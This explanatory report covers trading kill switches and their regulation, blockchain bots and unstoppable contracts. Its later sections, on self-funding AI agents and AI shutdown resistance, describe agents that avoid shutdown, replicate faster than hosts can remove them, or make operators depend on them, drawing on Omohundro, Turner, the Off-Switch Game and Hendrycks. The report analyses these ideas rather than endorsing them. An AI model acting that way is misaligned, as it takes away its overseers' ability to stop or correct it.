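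In Britain, the FCA's *MAR 5.3A Systems and controls for algorithmic trading* requires the trading venues it covers to be able to reject orders beyond set price and volume limits, and to slow the flow of orders if their systems are close to capacity. A venue may charge more for cancelled orders, but its fees must not encourage disorderly trading.

Other rules halt trading in a share or the whole market, regardless of which program is responsible. Soon after the crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC worked with the exchanges to introduce pauses in individual shares. Within months, typing and other order-entry errors set off pauses in the shares of The Washington Post Company and Progress Energy. Those early pauses began only after the price had moved too far.

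In 2013 the exchanges began to replace them with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. For most large companies' shares, the bands are set 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the trades at stub quotes on 6 May 2010.

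A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading across the market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. A 13% fall triggers a second 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next morning. The 15-minute halts do not apply near the end of the day.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What sets it off | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Broker or trading firm | An order that is too large, oddly priced or over the credit limit | Orders already in the book |
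| Execution throttle | Trading firm | A strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times | The firm's other strategies |
| Firm's kill switch | Trading firm | A decision by staff, or an automatic trigger | Losses on what the firm already holds |
| Exchange's kill switch | Exchange | A limit, or a decision by staff | The same program's orders on other exchanges |
| Price band | Exchanges | A price too far from the recent average | A faulty program that trades at normal prices |
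| Market-wide halt | Exchanges | A large fall in the S&P 500 | A faulty program on a calm day |

### One activation, second by second

A hypothetical firm makes a market in a fund that tracks a share index. Whenever its program buys shares in the fund, it sells index futures of the same value, so the firm loses little if the market falls. At 10:00 one morning, a software error makes the program buy 2,000 fund shares a second at $50 each and stop selling futures.

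Five seconds later, an alert appears on the screens of the trader and a risk manager. The program has bought 10,000 shares, worth $500,000. The trader and risk manager spend another 25 seconds making sure this isn't a genuine rush of sellers. The risk manager then activates the kill switch for this one algorithm.

The firm's system first blocks new orders from the algorithm, so that the algorithm can't replace old orders as the system cancels them. The system then finds every standing order with the algorithm's identifier and sends a cancellation to each exchange. Before the cancellations arrive, other traders sell the firm another 500 shares. The exchanges confirm the cancellations, and staff compare the firm's records with those of the exchanges.

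The program now has no orders anywhere, but the firm owns 60,500 shares worth about $3 million. It has no futures to offset them, so each 1% fall in the market will cost it about $30,000. The program's ordinary offers to sell might have reduced the holding, but the switch has withdrawn them too.

Someone now has to decide what to do with the shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, but selling slowly leaves the firm exposed for longer. The best choice is probably to sell $3 million of futures through another system and then sell the shares gradually. That is easy if the risk manager stopped only one algorithm. If she stopped all of the firm's trading, the system that trades futures is off too, and staff may have to phone a broker.

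The European Commission anticipated this problem. Under RTS 6, firms must have another way to manage their orders and positions after a shutdown, a policy on when to use the kill switch, and staff who have trained for such emergencies. They must test these plans every year.

### What can go wrong with a kill switch?

Stopping a program can leave its owner with more risk. In the example, the broken program had already failed to sell the futures. But if someone stops a healthy program halfway through a pair of trades, the switch itself creates the unprotected position. A firm that balances shares against futures may also need to keep trading to stay balanced. Such a firm is often safer if it stops taking on new risk but still allows trades that reduce risk.

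A kill switch can also harm the market, because one firm's withdrawal may set off pauses at others. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without causing disorder, and ESMA suggests gradual procedures to achieve this. This conflicts with the demand for immediate cancellation. A runaway algorithm should stop at once, but a sound market-making program in a falling market does less damage if it reduces its offers in steps. A firm can stop at once or in steps if it is able to withdraw any chosen group of orders.

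British rules also give market makers a reason to stay in the market. The FCA requires trading venues to sign agreements with firms that pursue market-making strategies there. These agreements commit market makers to posting firm quotes at competitive prices, so that other traders can rely on some liquidity. A market maker can still use its off switch, but the agreement makes frequent or casual use harder to justify.

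Flanagan reported a worry that exchanges would set their limits too high for the switches ever to matter. Exchanges have an incentive to do this because tight limits interrupt paying customers. But even a loose limit can help in a very large failure. If losses scaled with positions, a limit of $500 million would have cut Knight's loss to about $35 million. A loose limit helps much less with a program that loses $2 million a day and never comes near the limit.

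Others told Flanagan that monitoring would always be too slow, because the program would have moved on before anyone could react. This is a fair criticism of alerts and of switches that people operate. It doesn't apply to a pre-trade control, because the order has to wait for the check, a delay that users of naked access were trying to avoid.

The hardest problem may be telling a runaway algorithm from a busy one. An exchange sees a flood of orders but doesn't know whether the firm is serving a large customer. An alarm might catch 99% of runaway algorithms and go off by mistake on one normal day in 1,000. If a firm has a runaway algorithm on one day in 10,000, about ten of every 11 alarms will be mistakes.

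Pressing the switch at every alarm could still be right, because a one-in-11 chance of a real fault would have justified disconnecting Knight's router, or even the whole firm. But people who have seen ten false alarms may not take the eleventh seriously. This favours a design like the execution throttle, which stops the program automatically and lets people decide whether to restart it.

A British official interviewed for *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study of how firms apply RTS 6, thought that regulators were a long way from having a kill switch of their own. The official said that regulators might be well placed to hold one because they can see trading across several exchanges, but doubted that they would spot a problem quickly enough to use it.

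### The dispute over Regulation AT

The SEC's rule covers shares and options on shares, but not futures such as the E-mini. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed a detailed rule for futures, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required pre-trade controls at exchanges, trading firms and the brokers that clear the firms' trades. Trading firms would also have needed a way to disconnect their algorithms and cancel their orders. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

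Most of the argument was about source code. The proposal required firms to keep a record of their algorithms' code and show it to CFTC or Justice Department staff on request. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable possession, and the government would normally need a subpoena to obtain it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who later became the CFTC's chairman, strongly opposed giving the government access without one. In November 2016 the CFTC offered to require the commissioners' own approval for each request, but this compromise did not satisfy the critics.

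There is a reasonable case for giving regulators access to the code, because investigators need to know what a program was supposed to do when it failed, and a copy from that day can help settle the question. But regulators don't need the code to stop a program, since blocking its orders works just as well if nobody outside the firm has read it. The dispute over access therefore held up controls that were much less controversial.

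The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three short principles that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. Exchanges must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

Supporters of the principles argued that exchanges understand their own markets and can update their controls faster than a regulator can rewrite a rule. But an exchange then decides which controls are adequate while earning fees from the firms it restrains. Competition between exchanges could make this conflict of interest worse, much as it did for brokers offering naked access. Competition is less of a danger in futures than in shares, because a contract such as the E-mini trades on only one exchange, and a firm that dislikes the controls there can't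 trade the same contract elsewhere.

One weakness of detailed rules is that firms may do only what the rules list. One interviewee in *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* said that a month before RTS 6 took effect, their firm hired consultants and asked them to do the minimum. Another firm slowed down some algorithms to escape the stricter requirements, which may have been evasion, but slower algorithms are also easier to stop.

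### The rules in 2026

The main differences between countries are in how much detail the rules contain and who has to do the stopping.

In the European Union, RTS 6 still sets the basic requirements, and ESMA's 2026 briefing tells national supervisors how to apply them. Britain has kept the same requirements but is changing how it supervises firms. In its *Wholesale markets report*, the FCA promises to supervise more flexibly and focus on outcomes, though it may open enforcement investigations into serious failings. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA regulatory priorities report 2026 wholesale markets and wholesale buy side* (2026) lists robust trading controls among the regulator's expectations.

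The FCA also planned to consult during 2026 on making markets more resilient to outages. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* reports that firms told the FCA about 170 operational incidents in 2025, and that outside suppliers were the root cause of 26% of them. The count includes operational problems of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often trading algorithms ran out of control. But the suppliers' share is a reason for a firm not to assume that its kill switch will work if a supplier's system fails.

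In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers' access to share and options markets, and the CFTC's principles cover futures. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) reports that the SEC sought comments in July 2025 on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, which still included the chief executive's yearly certification.

India's newest rules also cover small investors who trade through a broker's software connection. The exchange can block a single algorithm using the identifiers on its orders, but a mislabelled order could lead the exchange to stop the wrong program.

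### Do firms have switches that work?

*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* is based on interviews in 2021 with 19 people, including 13 senior staff at investment firms and three regulators. Unusually, the interviews covered kill switches directly. Several people said their firms had one, but at some firms it was part of the automated system, while at others it was a chain of people who would step in. One senior manager said their firm had no kill switch as such because it didn't trade with its own money, but the European requirement has no exception for firms that trade only for customers.

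No interviewee discussed who had access to the switch, even though RTS 6 requires compliance staff to be able to use it or reach someone who can. The study suggests that these firms may never have used their switches, even in a test, though interviewees may have been reluctant to talk about it. A compliance manager thought very few people outside the trading and programming teams understood what each algorithm did. If so, it would be hard for anyone else to judge when to stop one.

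The interviewees also said little about price limits and throttles. According to the study, the limits may work smoothly, or firms may have set them so loosely that they hardly ever bind, but the interviews don't show which is true. The participants were found through professional contacts, and people at badly run firms may have been less willing to talk, so controls could be worse than the interviews suggest.

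The FCA had better access to firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Its staff examined the ten firms' own assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met some of the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so orders that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Firms also started new algorithms with small trades that their own staff watched closely.

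The weaknesses were mostly in what people knew and who was responsible. Some firms tested their programs against too few kinds of market stress. Others hadn't written down who was in charge of particular controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand how the controls worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms didn't name the people allowed to operate them, so in an emergency staff could lose minutes looking for someone who can safely shut a program down.

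According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they have done what it asked. It had sent no further data requests by September 2025, a month after publishing the review. The published findings don't cover kill switches. They are good evidence that these firms can block a bad order, but they don't show how quickly any of them could cancel its orders already in the market.

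## What happens on blockchains, where some trading programs have no off switch?

A kill switch works because someone between a trading program and the market can refuse the program's orders, but on a public blockchain there may be no one who can do that.

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on thousands of computers. The computers add new transactions in batches called blocks, and Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a block about every 12 seconds. People can also store programs on the ledger. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, and they run whenever someone pays a fee to call them. Some smart contracts are exchanges that hold a pool of two currencies and swap one for the other at a price set by a formula.

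### Who holds the off switch?

Many blockchain trading programs are bots that run on their operator's own computer and send transactions to the blockchain. The operator can shut a bot down, as any trading firm can, but transactions it has already sent may still go through.

A smart contract may instead have a pause function, which lets whoever holds a special key make the contract refuse new deposits or trades. Sometimes the same key also lets them replace the code. The holder may be a company or a group in which, for example, three of five members must sign.

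Some contracts have no such key, because their makers left it out or gave it up. Nobody can then change or halt the program unless the people who run the network's computers agree to stop running it. Its stoppability is close to zero, but it shows no shutdown resistance. It sits on the ledger and runs only when someone calls it.

### Bots that prey on each other

Transactions often wait in public view before they enter a block, and whoever assembles the block decides their order. The profit available from choosing that order is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) explains MEV through the "sandwich attack".

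Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and $1 million, and its formula keeps the product of those two numbers constant. A customer who spends $50,000 should get 47.6 coins. But a bot detects the waiting order and spends $50,000 first, so it gets the 47.6 coins and the customer gets only 43.3. The bot then sells its coins back to the pool for about $54,750, a profit of about $4,750 before fees.

A bot's transactions can be visible too, so other bots can copy them, even when they are thefts. Radar Digital's *Ethereum* reports that an attack in November 2026 drained $3.42 million from a K3 Capital vault in eight minutes. A bot copied the exploit and withdrew $1.91 million of that, then paid a large part of it to get priority over its competitors. The block builders received $1.78 million, more than the original attacker did. Share traders who compete on speed spend their winnings on faster cables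 and radio links, whereas these bots pay much of theirs directly to whoever controls the order of transactions.

A program that takes any trade that looks profitable is also easy to bait. On 20 June 2026 someone took about $7.5 million from JaredFromSubway, one of Ethereum's most active MEV bots. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* describes a fake market of impostor tokens and rigged pools. While making trades there, the bot gave the fake tokens' contracts permission to spend its real tokens. Those permissions stayed open, and the attacker later used them to take the real tokens.

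Bot operators commonly guard against bait by simulating a trade before they send it and by writing the transaction so that it cancels itself if the bot would end up with less money. Both checks catch a trade that loses money immediately, but here the loss came afterwards. A better safeguard would treat every open permission as a possible loss and revoke it once the trade is done. Switching off the bot wouldn't have saved the money, because the permissions would have stayed on the ledger. Similarly, Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after it stopped its router.

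### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million from MEV bots in 12 seconds. Prosecutors alleged that they had baited the bots and exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the validators that check new Ethereum transactions. The brothers' lawyers called it a legitimate trading strategy.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related offences, and a jury deadlocked in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them both. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and she found that the government hadn't proved one. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" without terms of use or the safeguards of regulated markets. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million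 cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she did not decide whether they had behaved morally or had committed some other crime. A 1977 Supreme Court precedent bars prosecutors from appealing an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury, so the case is probably over.

Navinder Sarao's false orders also misled other traders' programs, but he placed them on a futures market, where spoofing is a crime. If other courts follow Clarke, owners whose bots are tricked on Ethereum can expect less help from fraud law, so the bots' own defences become more valuable.

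### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the best-known test of whether a government can stop a smart contract, though it isn't a trading program. It hides where money came from. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws it to a different account by providing a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts.

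The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had laundered money through it. Americans could no longer legally use it. Its website went offline, and some firms that help assemble blocks refused its transactions. But others accepted them, and the contracts kept working for anyone willing to take the legal risk.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts. The law allowed it to block foreigners' property, and the court held that these contracts are not property because no one can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. People could still be prosecuted, however. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers,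 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but deadlocked on two more serious charges.

The Tornado Cash contracts were still in use in June 2026, when whoever robbed the JaredFromSubway bot sent 1,000 ether through them, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

### Why would anyone want a program that nobody can stop?

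A key that can stop or change a program can also put the program's users at risk. The makers may use it to freeze or take customers' money, a thief may steal it, or a government may order the makers to use it. Traders have good reason to worry, because in 2022 it emerged that the exchange FTX had used its customers' collateral for other purposes, with losses of billions of dollars. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) links the growth of blockchain exchanges to that episode, because customers on these exchanges can check what is happening to their collateral.

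The case for a key that can pause a program is that programs have bugs. Suppose a contract holds $100 million, and each year there is a 4% chance that a thief finds a bug and takes everything. If a pause would save half the money, the key is worth $2 million a year on average. Now suppose the key also lets its holder replace the code, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to take everything. That risk costs users an average of $1 million a year, so they are still better off with the key. If the chance of misuse is 3%, the risk costs them $3 million a year, which is more than the key is worth.

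A key that can pause the contract but not move money avoids most of this danger, although its holder could still lock customers in while prices fall. The holder also has to act quickly, since an attack like the one on K3 Capital's vault can be over in eight minutes.

Evidence on which design attracts more money is indirect. Chitra reports that blockchain exchanges raised their share of trading in perpetual futures, the most popular crypto derivative, from roughly 1% in 2024 to over 8% in 2025. Much of the growth came from Hyperliquid, a hybrid exchange where anyone can deposit or withdraw without permission but a small group controls certain operations. Chitra argues that this control let the exchange respond to emergencies that a fully decentralised one could hardly have handled.

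That doesn't prove that the emergency powers attracted traders, because hybrids could also offer more leverage than early decentralised exchanges, which couldn't go much above five times. Still, about nine-tenths of the trading remained on exchanges run by companies, so most of these traders evidently tolerate a venue that somebody can halt. Tornado Cash's users had less reason to tolerate that, since anyone able to halt it could also have been ordered to do so.

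### A venue that protects itself: October 2025

A perpetual future is a contract that tracks an asset's price and never expires. Traders usually hold it with leverage. In an example adapted from Chitra's, a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000. The exchange plans to close the position once the price has fallen 9%, while $100 of the trader's money is left. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can find a buyer, the position has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader put up, and someone else must cover the difference.

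An insurance fund usually covers the shortfall. If the fund isn't large enough, the exchange closes winning traders' positions and uses part of their profits to cover the rest. This is called auto-deleveraging. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) points out that it affects traders who are solvent and usually in profit.

Some of them were only trying to limit their risk. A trader who owns $10,000 of Bitcoin may hold a $10,000 bet against Bitcoin to cancel the risk. If the price falls 12%, she breaks even. But if the exchange closes her bet when the price is down 6%, and the price goes on to fall the full 12%, she loses $600.

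On 10 October 2025 crypto prices plunged, and exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions, according to Reverre. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes and used auto-deleveraging repeatedly. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the episode from public records. It estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to, and that the best rule tested would have taken about $3 million too much. The estimate depends on the prices at which the exchange could have closed positions in a collapsing market. Critics have questioned those assumed prices and how much the exchange could have known at the time.

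The exchange stayed solvent at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong. It defends this by saying the alternatives were worse. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* says that exchanges prefer auto-deleveraging to defaulting or to reclaiming money afterwards. Chitra and colleagues add that any delay could start a run, in which customers withdraw their money before the exchange has shared out the losses.

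Traders can punish an exchange that takes too much from them by moving to a competitor. By the end of November 2025, Hyperliquid had lost nearly half of its open interest, the total size of its customers' open positions, and several commentators blamed its deleveraging. Binance's open interest had recovered to its earlier level, even though Chitra's comparison suggests that Binance had overused auto-deleveraging far more. Hyperliquid's records are public and Binance's are not, so traders may have punished Hyperliquid because they could measure how much it had overused auto-deleveraging.

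### Agents that must earn their own keep

In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced the Automaton, an AI agent meant to pay for its own computing. Sigil called it the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the agent has a crypto wallet and can rent servers, buy web domains and pay for its own use of AI models without a person approving each step. It spends less when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero.

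This is a built-in off switch triggered by the agent's balance rather than by its owner. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, found it worrying that the design's goal is survival rather than completing tasks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Christopher also wrote that the project had not yet shown it could deliver at meaningful scale.

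The accounts published since then are mostly about agents running out of money. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post by Fortune Cat in the voice of an agent on the project's servers, reports a balance of $7.61 after more than 230 hours. Another agent's blog, samiopenlife, which has no connection with the Automaton, reports spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. Nobody has audited either account, and two agents are too few to generalize from.

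Wider data also suggest there is little money for such agents to earn. x402 is a payment system that lets software buy web services with digital dollars. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents per payment and $7.58 per seller. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 137 million x402 payments over 280 days and found that about 85% were either fictitious or between linked accounts. Among sellers in the main catalogue that had received any payment, the median had earned $3.96 in total, enough to run the $30-a-day agent for about three hours.

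Announcements about trading agents also go beyond the evidence. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten crypto projects that offer AI investment agents and found that many gave no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own. Investors had still valued the tokens of such projects at over $3 billion.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an agent would need to become both self-funding and hard to stop. It must first earn at least as much as it spends. The company that hosts it could still switch it off, so it must also start copies on other servers faster than hosts remove them. For example, if hosts remove ten of 100 copies in a day and the other 90 start 12 new ones, the population grows to 102. Each copy can earn money and launch further copies, so removing one doesn't stop the others.

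Developers could have a commercial reason to build such agents. Qu and colleagues argue that the main threats to a profitable agent are often platforms that suspend its account or change their policies. They think one that doesn't depend on any single platform should earn more reliably. Developers may still want control, though. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer, who could halt their growth by withdrawing the money.

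They concluded in April 2026 that economic difficulty was part of the reason no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. The closest thing to a working lineage may be in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), where each server inherits its economic settings from its parent and buys new servers with Bitcoin. The developers tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, before any full-scale live deployment.

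## Why might competition lead AI agents to resist being stopped?

Those servers copy themselves because their developers wrote code for it. Researchers have offered two arguments that AI agents could come to resist being stopped without anyone writing such code. The first is that an agent might work out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and resist for that reason. This argument applies even to a single agent with no rivals, though competition can strengthen it. The second is that selection among many agents might favor resistance, because people may keep using and copying the ones that happen to be hard to switch off, even if no agent ever reasons about it.

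### Staying on to finish the job

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any efficient system with a goal would also try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, gather resources and avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) illustrates this with a chess program whose only goal is to win. The program has a reason to stay on until the game ends, because it can't win once it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means.

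A reason to resist being stopped matters only if an agent can notice an approaching shutdown and do something about it. A program that calculates quotes has neither ability, but an LLM agent might be able to learn of the shutdown by reading its owner's email and respond by running commands on its owner's server.

A goal of protecting capital doesn't by itself make an agent easy to stop. Suppose an agent trades with $1 million and aims to have as much money as possible at the end of the day. After it loses $50,000, a supervisor wants to stop it. If the agent expects to lose another $20,000 by continuing, stopping serves its goal. If it expects to win back $20,000, it has a reason to keep trading. Its willingness to stop therefore depends on its forecast, and the supervisor may want to stop it because that forecast is wrong.

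In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the premise of this argument. He argues that the "goals" of software are narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the drives of an evolved animal. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. Many AI systems are also loose collections of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear, so there is no lasting agent to preserve.

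This is a good objection to the idea that every intelligent machine will try to keep running forever. It is weaker against Omohundro's argument, which requires the agent to have a goal only while its task lasts. An agent halfway through a day's work can have a reason to avoid being shut down at noon, even if it would sit idle all evening.

### How many goals favour staying on?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts the argument in mathematical form. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. It models shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

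Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, which are shutdown and three ways of working. The rewards per step are 1, 2, 3 and 4, one for each state, and they can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, so an agent maximizing its average reward should accept shutdown in those six cases and stay on in the other 18. With 1,000 states instead of four, shutdown would be best in only one case in 1,000.

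The general theorem uses the same kind of reshuffling of rewards among states. Whatever the initial rewards, most ways of reassigning them make it optimal for the agent to end up in a state other than shutdown, as long as it has several other states to settle in. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most possible rewards, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

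The proof covers agents that act optimally to maximize their long-run average reward in a finite world where they can observe everything relevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents rarely act optimally and that most real tasks involve hidden information, but they expect their main conclusions to hold in those cases too. If an agent gives most weight to reward in the next minute, reaching a better state may also not be worthwhile.

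For developers, the main qualification is that "most" counts all 24 arrangements equally, and developers don't pick rewards at random. A firm that wants a stoppable agent will look for one of the six that would produce one. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify ones that avoid the problem. Their theorem is a reason to expect that careless design will often produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but it doesn't give the probability that careful design will. Competition could make shutdown avoidance more likely if the race to release a product leaves developers less time to be careful.

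### An agent that would rather ask

An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to leave its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that wants whatever is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

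Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gets 4 more on average by waiting than by acting, because the human blocks only the bad action. If the switch instead shut the robot down at random 40% of the time, the robot would average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it gets by acting. The robot therefore has a reason to protect itself from random shutdowns, but not from shutdown by a well-informed person.

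But people make mistakes. If the human judges correctly 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 60%, it is worth only 2, the same as acting. In this example, waiting is better than acting only if the human is right more often than the robot would be by simply going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Their model of human error is more favorable to the human than this example, since it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

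The better an agent's decisions are, the less it gains from waiting for human approval, which is a problem for its supervisors. If the agent's proposed actions are good 95% of the time, acting without waiting is worth 9 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.5. The benefit of waiting falls from 4 to 0.5, and a human who is right only 90% of the time would do more harm than good. The agent might also be wrong about how often its actions are good.

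### What if waiting costs money?

Waiting does not lower the agent's payoff in the original game. If it lowered the payoff by more than 4 in the example with the table, the agent would do better to act at once. For the agent that is right 95% of the time, any reduction above 0.5 would make acting at once the better choice.

In a market, a competitor may take the opportunity while the human is deciding, which removes both the possible gain and the possible loss. The robot in the table should then act at once if the chance of losing the opportunity is above two-thirds. When firms win races by millionths of a second, that chance is practically 100%.

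This is one way competition on speed could weaken supervision, but it mainly affects the requirement that an agent get approval before acting. A firm can let an agent act at once and still be able to stop it at any moment. A market maker's kill switch, for example, adds almost no delay until someone uses it. Competition on speed therefore gives firms a strong reason to stop approving individual actions, but a much weaker reason to give up the switch. An order to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, and an agent like the robot in the game would treat it that way.

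Developers face a related choice about how much uncertainty to build in. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the facts. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

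So a developer with impatient customers has a reason not to exaggerate an agent's doubts. The developer has no reason to make the agent overconfident either, since that also lowers its value in the model. But this assumes that customers eventually notice the agent's bad actions. The firm that compared two market-making programs for 20 days probably didn't see a bad day, and customers who try out an overconfident agent for a month may not see its bad actions either.

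The game also has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

### Selection without reasoning

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that agents could end up preserving themselves even if none of them intended to. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy what works, and even an agent trained from scratch usually reuses an earlier design or training data. Some kinds of agent will also spread faster than others.

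Those premises are hard to dispute, but trading programs also meet all three conditions and don't resist being stopped. The premises Hendrycks adds are controversial.

One reason is that an agent spreads more easily if it is hard to switch off. He imagines two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and one that people have built into their daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, leaving the second running. An agent could make people less likely to deactivate it by arguing that an easy off switch makes it less reliable, or by making its operators depend on it.

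Suppose customers start with equal numbers of easy-to-remove and entangled agents, and each year drop 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the entangled ones. After five years, about 17% of the easy agents and 59% of the entangled ones remain, so nearly four in five survivors are hard to remove. Knight's unused Power Peg code lasted nine years in much the same way.

But an agent can survive for years without spreading to other firms, as Power Peg did. Suppose new customers hear which agents are hard to leave, and each remaining easy agent leads to 0.5 new sales a year while each entangled one leads to only 0.1. The number of easy agents then grows by 5% a year (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), and the number of entangled ones falls by 1% (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). Whether resistance spreads therefore depends on what new customers know and want, as well as on how hard it is for old customers to leave.

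Hendrycks also argues that competition will overwhelm people's attempts to select safe agents. A company whose agent has gone months without needing correction will cut supervision to save money. A less scrupulous company will tell its agent not to get caught breaking the law, rather than not to break it. That agent has more options and may earn more, so rivals face pressure to do the same. As evidence, he notes that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas developers now train systems whose workings they only partly understand, because those systems perform better.

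He concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense. Lions that kill other males' cubs, for example, leave more offspring without needing to understand evolution.

### Who does the breeding?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't determine which traits will spread. Farm animals and pets meet the conditions too, but a breeder decides which dogs have puppies and usually doesn't breed one that attacks people. According to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI developers may likewise choose obedient systems because they and their customers want them.

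Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI evolves in a less Darwinian way than animals do. Mutations in nature are blind and mostly small, whereas engineers make large changes on purpose and can partly predict the effects. Engineers also borrow features from unrelated systems, so the lines of descent mix. The point about foresight is stronger, because foresight lets people remove a dangerous trait before it does harm, while borrowing can help a profitable trait spread, as it does when trading firms imitate each other's strategies.

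They don't accept that ruthless competition between companies amounts to blind selection, because a breeder under commercial pressure still chooses what to breed. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. They also leave the argument from reasoning aside, so their paper doesn't rule out that an agent people bred for obedience could reason its way to avoiding shutdown.

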